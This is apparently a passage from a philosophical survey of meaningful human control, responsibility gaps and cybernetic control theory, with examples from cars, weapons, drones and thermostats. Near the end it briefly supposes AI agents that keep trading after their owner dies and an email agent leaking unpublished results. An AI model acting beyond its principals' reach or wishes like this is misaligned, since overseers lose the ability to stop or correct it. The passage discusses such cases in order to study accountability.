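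Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions. They treat the machine, its operators, its surroundings and the rules for its use as parts of the mechanism through which people act. Reasons-responsiveness then becomes the tracking condition, and ownership becomes the tracing condition. Meaningful human control requires both, so people lose it when either fails.

#### Tracking

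The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A thermometer tracks the temperature because its reading would have been different if the temperature had been different. Similarly, if a commander wants a weapon to hold fire when there are children at the target, the weapon must detect children when they are there, must not report them when they are absent, and must hold fire because of what it detects.

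Good results do not show that a system is under control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly. Most of its wolf pictures had snow on the ground, and it had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky photographed in snow as a wolf. Its users lacked the kind of control they thought they had, even while every answer was right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare systems that fail to track reasons to people acting under the influence of drugs or phobias, whose minds still cause their behaviour but do not rationally control it.

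The whole system has to satisfy this condition, and the reasons can belong to any relevant human, including a designer, a programmer or a legislator. The reasons need not be good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon she knows cannot comply with the laws of war. If the weapon does what she wants, they say, it is under meaningful human control, even though she is a war criminal.

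Tracking also depends on where people use the machine. A driverless car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it has a lane to itself. If the city then opens that lane to bicycles, the tracking condition can suddenly fail even though the car has not changed. The archer who moved to a windy headland lost control in the same way, but the people who lose control of the car may be far away from it.

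#### Tracing

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be able to understand, two things: what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that other people may rightly hold that person responsible for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the military commanders are responsible for how they use it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The condition fails because the necessary understanding is split between the two groups and nobody has both parts.

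Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can easily meet this condition. They cite the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A general could sign a form without understanding these things.

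For the same reason, a company cannot satisfy the condition just by choosing someone to blame. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) makes this point about the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The person responsible needs suitable training and a system that lets them act on their responsibility.

The drunk driver's responsibility traces back to a past decision, whereas this condition requires someone who understands the machine well enough to prevent harm. People can therefore lose meaningful control of a machine that has not changed, for example when the last engineer who understood it retires and nobody else could readily learn how it works. The loss can also be partial. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) describes a model he and colleagues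 developed to score tracing for automated cars. The model rates how far each person involved with the car can exert meaningful control.

### Cars that switch between human and automated driving

In 2016, a Tesla driver died when his car, running on "Autopilot", hit a lorry that the system had not recognised. Tesla required drivers to stay alert and take over when necessary, and the brakes would have worked if he had pressed them. In one sense, he could have controlled the car until the end.

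Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio analysed cars that can switch between human and automated driving. They ordered reasons by how close, or proximal, they are to the car's behaviour. A reason is more proximal when it is simpler and nearer in time to what the car does. The intention to steer right is very proximal, the plan to get home is more distant, and a society's traffic laws are more distant still. One movement of the car can serve all three.

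The Tesla responded well to the driver's proximal intentions. If he had braked, it would have slowed down. But he also intended to arrive alive, and the car could not detect the lorry or that he was in no position to intervene. A car that detected his inattention and stopped at the side of the road would have responded better to that more distant reason. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more meaningful control.

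They also sketch a simple rule for conflicts between reasons. The car should respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one, and should then follow the most proximal reason that remains. In one of their stories, Lucy is driving manually in thick fog and about to hit a wreck she cannot see. The car steers around it because her plan to get home safely overrides her intention to drive straight on. In another, John tries to drive past an accident, but his car disconnects the steering wheel and pedals and pulls over because the law requires him to help.

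John's story shows why we have to ask who has control. By Dennett's definition, John has lost control of his car, since he wants it to go on and can't make it. On Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's account, the car may still be under meaningful human control, because it responds to the reasons of the people who made the law. Both descriptions can be true, but knowing that the car is under human control would not reassure John much.

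### Which reasons, and whose

Veluwenkamp pointed out in 2022 that the tracking condition is ambiguous, because "reason" can mean two things. A motivating reason is what leads someone to act, such as a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If a driver tells a car to take a bridge, unaware that it has collapsed, the driver has a motivating reason to cross and a strong normative reason not to, so a car that tracks motivating reasons will drive into the river.

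Writers on meaningful human control have often taken tracking to concern motivating reasons, including people's plans and intentions. Veluwenkamp argues that it must concern normative reasons. People who act from an irresistible craving have a motivating reason, which consists of their desire for the drug and their belief about how to get it, but they lack control because they cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. The theory of control over machines can draw support from Fischer and Ravizza only if it uses "reasons" in the same sense as they do.

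It can be hard to say whose reasons a machine is tracking, because several people can share the same reason. If a car brakes because a child would otherwise get hurt, that fact is a reason for the driver, the manufacturer and the legislator. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, every moral reason is shared in this way. We then can't find out who controls the car by asking whose reasons it responds to. Veluwenkamp thinks the most plausible solution is to let tracing alone determine who is responsible. A failure of tracking would then show that humans had lost control, but not which humans.

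Kozlovski objects to tracking only normative reasons. If a gambling addict tells a car to drive to a casino, intending to gamble away a child's college fund, the decision is terrible, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. One proposal is to give each system explicit moral boundaries, so that a car would avoid driving across lawns but would not evaluate its passengers' destinations. This would make the requirement more manageable, but someone would still have to decide where to draw the boundaries.

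Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons often fail to settle what to do. He takes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Perhaps neither is better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Kozlovski thinks many important decisions are like this, such as how an officer should respond to a mutiny over unpaid wages. A system could give every relevant reason a number and calculate an answer, but there may be no correct numbers. He suspects that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's ordering by proximity has the same weakness.

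In such cases, a machine that recommends law and one that recommends the clarinet may track the reasons equally well. We therefore can't use tracking to determine whether a human controls which of the two the machine recommends. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that people settle such choices by committing to one option, which gives them a new reason to favour it. If she is right, someone who lets the machine choose gives up that part of the decision, even though the machine has made no mistake. Some theorists think machines should make no recommendation when reasons run out. Kozlovski warns that this could make them much less useful if such cases are common.

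### Control without intervention, and intervention without control

A system that meets both conditions can be under meaningful human control even when nobody can intervene. Some critics of autonomous weapons hold that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda argues that commanders can keep enough control by following a proper targeting procedure before they launch the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require a person to be close in space or time, but they do not think existing procedures are enough, because commanders may not understand the weapons.

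Someone can control what happens without being able to change it, as in the driving-school car, but only while the system can respond to whatever new reasons arise. Suppose a commander launches a weapon that she cannot recall, and a truce begins ten minutes later. She now has a decisive reason to stop the attack, but the weapon will continue unless it can detect the truce itself. Dennett's arrow cannot respond to any new reasons after it leaves the bow. A weapon that could recognise a truce, a surrender or a passing school bus would do better, but its designers would have to anticipate what might matter.

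People can lose meaningful control, or never have it, even while operating the controls. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, a human resources executive who has the final say on every job application. Herbert follows a computer's recommendation to reject an applicant called April, unaware that the system is biased against Black women. He has good grounds to trust the system because it is accredited, but it gives no explanations. He is in no position to understand what it is doing, and if nobody else is either, the tracing condition fails.

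Herbert never understood the system, so in his case control was absent from the start rather than lost. To see how control can be lost, suppose the owner of a partly automated car knows exactly when it needs help. One night, the manufacturer installs new software that makes the car brake for different obstacles, without explaining the change to anyone who uses the car. The next morning, the owner's hands are on the wheel and the steering works, but the owner's understanding of the car is out of date. If the manufacturer's engineers regard the owner as responsible for how the car behaves, there may now be nobody who satisfies the tracing condition. On this account, people lost meaningful control of the car overnight, perhaps months before it fails to brake for something.

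One could object that the owner lost only the ability to answer for the car that night, and still controls it in the ordinary sense until it does something they can't correct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that tracing is meant to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent accidents, as well as to take the blame for them. An owner who doesn't know about the new software will not watch for the obstacles it misses. But this reply works only where understanding the software would change what someone could do. If the software fails too quickly for any driver to react, explaining it to the owner would help them decide whether to use it, but not help them stop the car.

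## Control gaps in machines and organisations

If the updated car hits a cyclist before its owner can react, and neither the owner nor the engineers could have foreseen the crash, it is hard to say who is to blame. Andreas Matthias named this kind of problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He assumes that people can be responsible only for what they control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the manual, which sets out what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible because everyone knows how candles work, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because candles don't normally explode.

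Matthias thinks this arrangement breaks down when machines learn. He imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an expensive meeting. The lift learns the building's traffic patterns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. By the time it strands the executive, it has changed its own settings, and the manufacturer can no longer predict or control what it does in a given situation. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to bear responsibility for what it does. He also thinks society cannot do without these machines, and so will have to face this gap in responsibility.

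He traces the gap to a gradual loss of control. A programmer can inspect every statement of conventional code, but can only test a trained neural network and infer what it has learned. In genetic programming, where programs evolve through variation and selection, the programmer doesn't write the final program. But this is mostly a loss for programmers as a profession. Someone who trains a neural network never had line-by-line control of that network, so they lack this control but haven't lost it. The lift is a better example of loss, because the manufacturer could predict its behaviour better before it began to adapt.

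### Whether responsibility gaps exist

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that there are no responsibility gaps. They define one as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, although no human being can be blamed for it. They then argue that the definition is incoherent:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
2. If there is a reason to attribute it, it is possible to attribute it.
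3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it.

The second premise applies the general principle "reason implies can", and its plausibility depends on what "possible" means. Suppose someone poisoned a well five hundred years ago and left no trace. Blame seems fitting, but nobody can now work out whom to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can answer that this is only a problem of knowledge, since there was a poisoner. "Possible" then has to mean that a suitable target for the blame exists. But people who believe in responsibility gaps think blame can be fitting without a suitable target, so they have little reason to accept the premise.

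Veluwenkamp and Hindriks have another argument that does not need this principle. They think people who see a responsibility gap have usually overlooked one of two possibilities. One is that nobody is to blame. Someone who breaks a promise to help a friend move house because their own mother needs urgent care has done nothing wrong, and someone who acts wrongly under coercion has an excuse. The other is that someone is to blame indirectly, for something they did or failed to do earlier. In one of their examples, a factory machine fails and injures a worker because the safety officers and managers did not put safety measures in place. The people running the machine have an excuse, but the officers and managers do not.

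If the lift's manufacturer took proper care, the missed meeting was an accident. Matthias accepts in a footnote that the manufacturer may be to blame for selling the lift without warning buyers about such errors, but he treats this as a separate point. He also accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. In another of his examples, a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars loses it down a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Matthias says society simply bears the cost. He therefore needs to explain why we should look for someone to blame when a learning vehicle steers itself into the same hole.

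One possible reason is that we would blame a human who did what the machine did. The philosopher Robert Sparrow makes this comparison for autonomous weapons, noting that a human would face a war crimes charge for the same act. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this an anthropomorphic mistake. They think that if the weapon cannot respond to moral reasons, we should compare it to a young child, whom we would not blame either. They also reject the worry that companies could use machines to escape blame, because setting up a machine to do wrong in the hope of avoiding blame makes a person indirectly blameworthy.

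### Minimal and moral agents

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks treat autonomous machines and organisations as artificial agents. An autonomous machine has no operators, only what they call enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. An organisation has enablers and also operators, the members who contribute directly to what it does, such as the teachers in a school. It can still be an agent in its own right, because its procedures can produce decisions that none of its members supports.

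A minimal agent has mental states such as beliefs, desires or intentions, and can reason, decide and act on its own. A moral agent can also recognise moral reasons and act on them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this ability moral control. Fischer and Ravizza call it guidance control, but Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use a different name to stay neutral about how exactly it works.

Philosophers usually classify machines as minimal agents, because a machine can pursue goals without being able to respond to moral reasons. They often classify organisations as moral agents, partly because of an argument by David Copp. He imagines an organisation that does something wrong although every member has an excuse or a justification. He finds it implausible that nobody is to blame, so he concludes that the organisation itself must be a moral agent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that a company that responds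 only to prudential reasons, such as its own profits, is not a moral agent, however much we want to blame someone.

The classification determines how people think they should respond to an apparent gap. If an organisation is a moral agent, we can blame it, and the gap seems to need no further attention. If a machine is only a minimal agent, no one can be blamed, and Sparrow concludes that we may have to do without such machines. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think both responses miss the practical problem. A company that accepts the blame for an accident may be just as likely to cause another.

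The case of organisations also exposes a flaw in the argument that responsibility gaps are incoherent. Suppose a company is a moral agent and is to blame, while all its staff have excuses. Then blame is fitting, and we can blame the company but no human being. This meets both parts of Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's definition without contradiction. To make the argument work, they would have to define a gap as a case in which no agent, human or artificial, can be blamed.

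### Too much risk or too little control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks replace the responsibility gap with the control gap. In a 2023 article, they emphasised risk, saying that a machine has a control gap if it exposes others to more risk than is morally acceptable. In 2024, they defined a control gap as a shortfall between the causal control an agent actually has and the moral control it should have or emulate. A machine emulates moral control when it acts as if it were responding to moral reasons. They credit this definition to the 2023 article too and still hold that an agent has a control gap exactly when it poses unacceptable risks to others, so for them the change is mainly one of emphasis.

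Veluwenkamp and Hindriks support the link between control and risk by comparing two drivers. A drunk driver responds to reasons less well than a driver should, and so puts other people at unacceptable risk. A sober driver may also crash, perhaps because the sun is in her eyes. If she was neither negligent nor reckless, she is not to blame, and they conclude that the risk she posed was acceptable, even if the accident was terrible. They add that the acceptable level of risk can be lower for machines than for people, in reply to critics who took them to accept any machine that makes fewer mistakes than humans do.

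The two definitions give different results for an agent that has control and misuses it. Suppose engineers tell the board of a mining company that a dam above a village may burst. The board understands the danger and could pay for repairs, but votes to pay a dividend instead. The company exposes the villagers to far too much risk, so by the 2023 definition it has a control gap. By the 2024 definition it may have none, because moral control is an ability, which the company has but did not use well. The 2024 definition fits ordinary speech better here, since the board made a terrible decision but didn't lose control of the dam.

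Taken literally, the 2024 definition also compares two different things: causal control, which concerns what an agent brings about, and moral control, which concerns how it responds to reasons. A secret police force that can find and arrest anyone it likes has plenty of causal control, but having more would not make it respond better to moral reasons. The definition makes more sense if it compares how well the agent responds to moral reasons, or behaves as if it did, with how well it should.

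Tying acceptable risk to blame causes problems when a defect is hidden. Suppose a car's sensors wear out in a way that no test could have detected, and the car begins to miss pedestrians. The car seems to have a control gap. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that when an artificial agent has a control gap, its enablers must have failed in their duty. In this case, the enablers did nothing wrong. If the risk is acceptable because nobody is to blame for it, the car has no control gap even though it misses pedestrians. It would be better to say that a machine can have a control gap even when nobody is at fault.

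Matthias would object to relying on risk at all. He notes that even if 97 per cent of lifts perform within 1 per cent of their best, any particular lift may still make an error, so he thinks we cannot use the figure to decide who is responsible for that error. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks need figures like this because they want to know whether people should use the machine in the first place.

### Four ways to close a gap

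Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that there is a duty of moral control, a duty to make sure that an agent has no control gap. They call it a second-order obligation because it requires putting the agent in a position to meet its other obligations. Someone who has promised to drive friends home, for example, should stay sober so that they can drive safely. Moral agents have this duty themselves, and so do the enablers of artificial agents. If an artificial agent is only a minimal agent, only its enablers can carry out the duty.

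A small example shows how the duty works. Suppose a delivery drone breaks down and falls once in every 10,000 flights. Over farmland, one fall in 1,000 injures someone, which makes one injury in 10 million flights. Over a town, one fall in 20 injures someone, which makes one injury in 200,000 flights. If the acceptable limit is one injury in a million flights, the drone has a control gap over the town but not over the farmland. There are four ways to close it:

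1. **Moral agency.** The drone's designers could try to turn it into a moral agent, although nobody knows how to do this. It is more realistic for organisations. The philosopher Christian List proposes that regulators should permit powerful companies to operate only if their structures make them fit to bear responsibility for what they do.
2. **Meaningful human control.** The drone could have an operator who understands it and can steer it away from people. If the operator prevented four injuries in five, the drone would be within the limit. For an organisation, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest aligning members' roles better, so that information reaches the people who need it.
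3. **Safety engineering.** A parachute that prevented four injuries in five would have the same effect. Engineers call this a reactive barrier, because it limits the harm after something has gone wrong. A proactive barrier prevents the problem. A construction company, for example, could put electronic tags in its helmets, so that sensors at the entrance to a dangerous area can check that people are wearing them.
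4. **Social control.** A regulator could keep the drone away from the town. Similarly, an online casino might need a certificate from a security company before it can operate.

The first two methods give the agent more moral control or help it emulate moral control better. Safety engineering and social control instead reduce how much control it needs. A parachute, for example, closes the gap for a drone even though the drone falls as often as before and nobody has gained any control over its flight.

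List would allow a machine to be used in high-stakes settings if its legal representatives can bear responsibility for it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that having someone to hold responsible does not give the machine the control it lacks.

The duty of moral control also explains how people can be to blame before an accident happens. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call a control gap latent when it exists but hasn't yet led to a mistake. The enablers are directly to blame for leaving the gap open, and indirectly to blame for any accident that results. In an organisation, the gap may also excuse the operators. If bad management leaves staff short of supplies or under too much pressure, they may make mistakes that are the managers' fault.

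### Whether a control gap is a loss of control

A control gap exists when an agent has less control than it should have, whereas a loss of control occurs when someone has less control than they had before. A car that leaves the factory unable to recognise cyclists may have a control gap from its first day on the road, but nobody has lost control of it. A robot lawnmower behind a secure fence may have no control gap, although nobody steers it.

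Sometimes a control gap opens because an agent has lost control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give the example of a company that grows so quickly that its management structure becomes outdated. But a gap can also open when the agent has not changed. If a developer builds houses on the farmland under the drone's route, the drone's falls will injure more people, and it may need more control than it has.

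People can also lose control without any control gap. Suppose a careful driver loses control on black ice she could not have expected. She is not to blame, so by Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's standard the risk she posed was acceptable and she had no control gap. We therefore can't use their account to determine when she lost control, or even whether she did.

When people worry about losing control of a machine, they usually mean their own control over it, whereas a control gap concerns the machine's control over what it does. If engineers could turn a machine into a reliable moral agent, they would close its control gap, and the machine might behave well. But if no human could then influence or stop it, its owner would still have lost control of it.

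The idea of a control gap fits the phrase "out of control" better, since neither implies that anyone once controlled the machine. A control gap can also exist before the machine has done any harm. The idea even applies to the surveillance in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which works as the rulers want but doesn't respond to moral reasons. But something can be out of control without having a control gap. A toy car that loses its radio signal and drives in circles in an empty field is out of control, but it has no control gap because it poses no risk to anyone.

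### What remains of responsibility gaps

Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes splitting the idea of a responsibility gap into epistemic responsibility gaps, which are difficulties in finding out who is to blame, and control misalignments, which are problems with how control is distributed. The first concept is useful for courts and investigators, who have to assign blame after an accident, and the second for designers and regulators, who can change who controls what before one happens.

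Many arguments for responsibility gaps are really about the difficulty of identifying who is responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that people could hide their control of an AI agent behind anonymous shell companies. Someone may then be to blame, but the victims can't find out who. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that it is hard to blame one individual for what an AI agent does, because no user, developer or deployer has complete control over it. But people rarely have complete control of anything, and when it is hard to single out one person, several may share the blame.

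Business ethicists call this the problem of many hands. Llorca Albareda argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the responsibility gap for AI always reduces either to many hands or to the question of whether a collective can be responsible. If so, AI has not created a new kind of gap. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* describes a similar problem without AI. After routine but sloppy maintenance, a ship takes an approved route that is riskier than the alternatives. Defects in the ship and mistakes by its trained crew contribute to a crash that kills crew members. On traditional accounts, no individual or group is fully responsible for the harm. Defenders of the gap think many small faults can leave too little blame for such a serious result. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would reply that the amount of harm does not determine how much blame is fitting.

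In some cases, nobody may be even slightly at fault. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, notes that some people would hold military commanders responsible for what autonomous weapons do, because of the commanders' role. But if a self-driving car crashes because of an error that its developers could not reasonably have predicted, there may be nobody with a similar role. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call the crash an accident. Whether that answer is good enough depends partly on why we want to blame people.

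Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that if designers and operators can usually avoid blame, they have less incentive to prevent harm, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. They add that people may look for a scapegoat if their anger has no proper target. The duty of moral control partly addresses these concerns because it gives enablers a reason to make machines safer before anyone is hurt, but it does less for the victim of a crash that nobody could have prevented.

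Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think blame is only one of four kinds of responsibility at risk. A doctor who relies on an opaque system may be unable to explain a diagnosis to a patient. A government that buys its software from a private company may be unable to explain its decisions to the public. Engineers may not realise they have a duty to prevent harm, or may lack the ability or motivation to prevent it. These gaps can exist even when nobody deserves blame, so Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's arguments do not apply to them.

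Other writers try to make sure that someone is always responsible. Gong (2025) would assign responsibility mainly to people who voluntarily used their earlier control in a way that made the situation uncontrolled, and who expected to benefit. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that someone who sets an AI agent to work must answer for what it does, whether or not they were at fault, because they had a chance to take precautions. Their example is a research leader whose AI agent handles her email. If the agent sent unpublished results to a journalist, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would ask whether she or the developers had been careless, while Baum and colleagues would say she has to answer for the message even if she was careful. Both views can be right, because a person may owe others an explanation without deserving blame.

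But sometimes it is clear who is responsible for an AI agent and unclear who can control it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* also describes agents that trade shares from bank accounts they control themselves, and points out that an agent may keep running after its owner dies. Even if everyone knows who owned the agent and set it up, it can be stopped from trading only if someone alive is able to shut it down or freeze its accounts.

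## Control as regulation by feedback

To stop such an agent, someone would have to notice its trades, know which account to freeze and have the power to freeze it. Engineers include requirements like these when they describe control as a loop. The controller senses the state of a process, decides what to do and intervenes. It then senses the result and uses that information, called feedback, to decide what to do next.

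Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 °C. A thermometer measures the room's temperature, and a switch compares the reading with 20 °C, turning the boiler on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C. If someone opens a window, the room cools and the boiler comes on. The thermostat doesn't need to detect the open window, because it responds to the error that the window causes.

Each trip round the loop takes time. The boiler takes a minute to fire, the radiators take longer to warm the room, and the thermometer may update its reading only every few minutes. After the boiler goes off, the radiators are still hot, so the room keeps warming for a while. Delays like these limit how quickly and how fully any controller can correct an error.

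### Four conditions for controlling a process

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, draws on cybernetics to list four conditions for controlling a process. Each can fail in a thermostat:

1. The controller must have a goal. If a power cut wipes the set temperature from the thermostat's memory, everything still works, but there is no temperature for it to maintain.
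2. It must be able to affect the process. If the boiler breaks down, the switch closes and the room gets no warmer.
3. It must be, or contain, a model of the process. If an electrician swaps the wires for heating and cooling, the thermostat will cool a room that is already too cold, because its design assumes that the same switch still turns on the heat.
4. It must be able to observe the state of the process. If someone puts a lamp under the thermometer, the room can get cold while the reading stays at 22.

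Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), writing about safety management in nuclear power, give nearly the same list but replace the goal with a "preference function". This function ranks outcomes, so it can still guide a controller that cannot reach its target and must choose between a room at 17 degrees and one at 24.

Leveson thinks the model condition matters especially for accidents, because many happen when a controller acts on a false picture of the process. The software of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, treated noise from a sensor as a sign that the craft had landed, and shut down the descent engines. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring wrongly believing the doors to the car deck were shut.

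Both cases also involve observation. The lander's software had the wrong state because of a bad signal, and the captain would have known the correct state if he had seen the doors. This kind of error differs from a wrong model of how the process responds, as with the swapped wires. A better sensor would have helped the lander but not the thermostat, which already measures the temperature correctly and responds to it wrongly.

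Leveson presents the conditions as necessary, but meeting all of them does not guarantee control. In a very cold winter, a thermostat can have a goal, a working boiler, the right wiring and an accurate thermometer, and still fail to keep the room at 20 degrees because the boiler is too small.

### Enough responses for the disturbances

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, W. Ross Ashby (1956) measured a regulator's capacity by counting its possible responses. He imagined a game played on a table of outcomes, in which the disturbance determines the row, the regulator's response determines the column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Ashby assumed that the regulator can base its choice of column on the row. He also assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the regulator always gave the same response, each disturbance would produce a different outcome.

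Suppose a regulator has four responses to eight disturbances, and each response gives a different outcome for each disturbance. The regulator can then produce the same outcome for at most four disturbances, so the eight disturbances must lead to at least two outcomes. If it loses two responses, it can produce the same outcome for at most two disturbances, so there must be at least four outcomes.

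In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. If we measure variety in bits, by taking logarithms to base 2, division becomes subtraction:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Here the minimum is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, or two outcomes. After the loss, it rises to 3 − 1 = 2 bits, or four outcomes. Ashby points out that no invention could overturn the law, because it concerns how outcomes can be arranged in a table and does not depend on experiment.

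The law gives only the minimum number of outcomes, and fewer outcomes are not necessarily better. Suppose a current pushes a boat off course by a whole number of degrees from 0 to 7, and the helmsman can correct by 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees. To get only two outcomes, the helmsman must cancel the pushes of 0 to 3 degrees and leave an error of exactly 4 degrees after each larger push. It would be more sensible to correct every push as far as possible, which produces five different errors, from 0 to 4 degrees, but a smaller error on average.

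For this reason, Ashby also asks whether the outcomes fall within an acceptable set. If the boat can tolerate an error of 4 degrees, the helmsman can cope with all eight pushes. If a fault then limits the correction to 0 or 1 degree, pushes of 6 and 7 degrees leave errors of 5 and 6. The helmsman has lost control in two of the eight cases, which is more useful to know than the minimum number of outcomes.

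A regulator needs fewer responses if something else absorbs part of the disturbance, as insulation does in a house. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts a further term, K, from the minimum to account for this buffering. If eight kinds of weather affect an insulated house in only four different ways, K is 1 bit, and four responses could be enough to keep the temperature constant.

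Ashby thought the law was most useful for large systems. In his view, Hitler's power to regulate Germany was only that of one man, although people commonly said he had total control over it. This is a fair limit on what a dictator can personally respond to, but subordinates who carry out his wishes add responses of their own, and he may need to prevent only a few of the things that people could do. We cannot use the law to determine how much control he has until we know which outcomes he would accept.

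Control also depends on whether the responses work. One of Ashby's exercises concerns a car whose back wheels are skidding. The tail can slide left or right, and the driver can steer left or right, so the driver has two possible responses to two disturbances. On ice without any grip, the driver can still turn the wheel both ways, but steering no longer affects the slide. The driver has lost control, which we could not detect by counting the possible responses.

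Not every regulator can identify a disturbance before responding to it. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, distinguish regulation that responds to errors from regulation that responds to their causes. A centre in a cow's brain increases heat production only after the blood has cooled. The cow's skin also senses cold air, so its body can start to produce more heat before its blood cools. Regulation by error always leaves some variation, whereas regulation by cause could in principle be perfect. An ordinary thermostat needs small errors in order to work, so a room that is half a degree too cold does not by itself show that the thermostat has lost control.

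### What the good regulator theorem proves

Leveson's model condition resembles the claim in the title of Conant and Ashby's paper. They wanted to show that designers of complex regulators have to model the system being regulated, and that a brain must also model what it regulates to regulate successfully and efficiently for survival.

In their theorem, the state of the system and the action of the regulator together determine the outcome. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcomes are, and is zero if the outcome is always the same. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator's actions are a function of the system's states, so it takes the same action whenever the system is in a given state.

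To prove it, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, with different outcomes. It could make the outcomes more predictable by shifting towards the action that leads to the more common outcome, so it was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its action in a given state only if the outcome stays the same, and the simplest one always takes the same action in that state.

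Conant and Ashby's theorem does not prove that every good regulator must be a model. They accept that an optimal regulator need not be a model if it is unnecessarily complex. They claim in their summary that there is an isomorphism, a one-to-one match between regulator and system, but a function need not be one-to-one, since it can assign the same action to many states. Because they define success by low entropy alone, a thermostat that reliably kept a living room at 5 °C would count as optimal.

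Most of the confusion about the good regulator theorem comes from the word "model". John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says the claim is false if making a model has its usual sense of reconstructing a system's variables or structure from information about them. The theorem shows that a simplest optimal regulator behaves *as if* it first worked out the state of the system and then chose an action, but it need not do this internally. A card that lists the right valve setting for each state of a furnace would satisfy the theorem, although nothing on the card describes how a furnace works.

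*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) repeats the complaints that the definitions are loose and that the proof does not clearly establish its main claim. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a more general theorem by changing what it means to have a model. They start with a set of good states, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. A thermostat is a good regulator if the thermostat and room together have some collection of good states that they never leave once they are in it. For each state of the thermostat, an observer can then list the room states paired with it in this collection and treat the list as what the thermostat believes.

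For example, if the boiler comes on at 20 degrees and goes off at 22, an observer could say that a thermostat with its boiler on believes the room is no warmer than about 22. Virgo and colleagues show that such beliefs change consistently with new readings exactly when the pair never leaves the collection. If a builder knocks down a wall and the boiler can no longer keep the room warm enough, the pair leaves the collection, and the observer can no longer interpret the thermostat this way.

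A model of this kind can be trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open, so the theorem lets an observer attribute beliefs to it. Those beliefs never change, because the doorstop has only one state, whereas a detective's beliefs change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that one should design a regulator by first building a model.

Leveson's condition is safest when read weakly, as requiring that the controller's actions suit the process. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) presumably uses this weak sense when it describes a thermostat as containing a model of room temperature. The theorem does not show whether a human controller also needs to understand the process. Someone following a good checklist may control a machine they do not understand until something happens that the checklist doesn't cover.

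### Losing an input

Control theory, the mathematics of such loops, has an exact test for whether commands can reach every part of a system. In the simplest case, n numbers describe the state of the system, and the state changes in steps:

next state = A × present state + B × command

The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the command affects it. The system is controllable if some sequence of commands can take it from any state to any other. This is true exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, meaning that its columns point in n independent directions. A command first moves the state in the direction B, one step later A has turned that movement into AB, and so on. If these directions together cover the whole space, some combination of commands can reach any state.

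In a two-variable system with A = diag(0.5, 2) and B = (1, 1), the settling variable halves at every step if no command is applied, and the runaway variable doubles. Each command is added equally to both variables. Because AB = (0.5, 2) points in a different direction from B, the matrix [B, AB] has rank 2 and the system is controllable.

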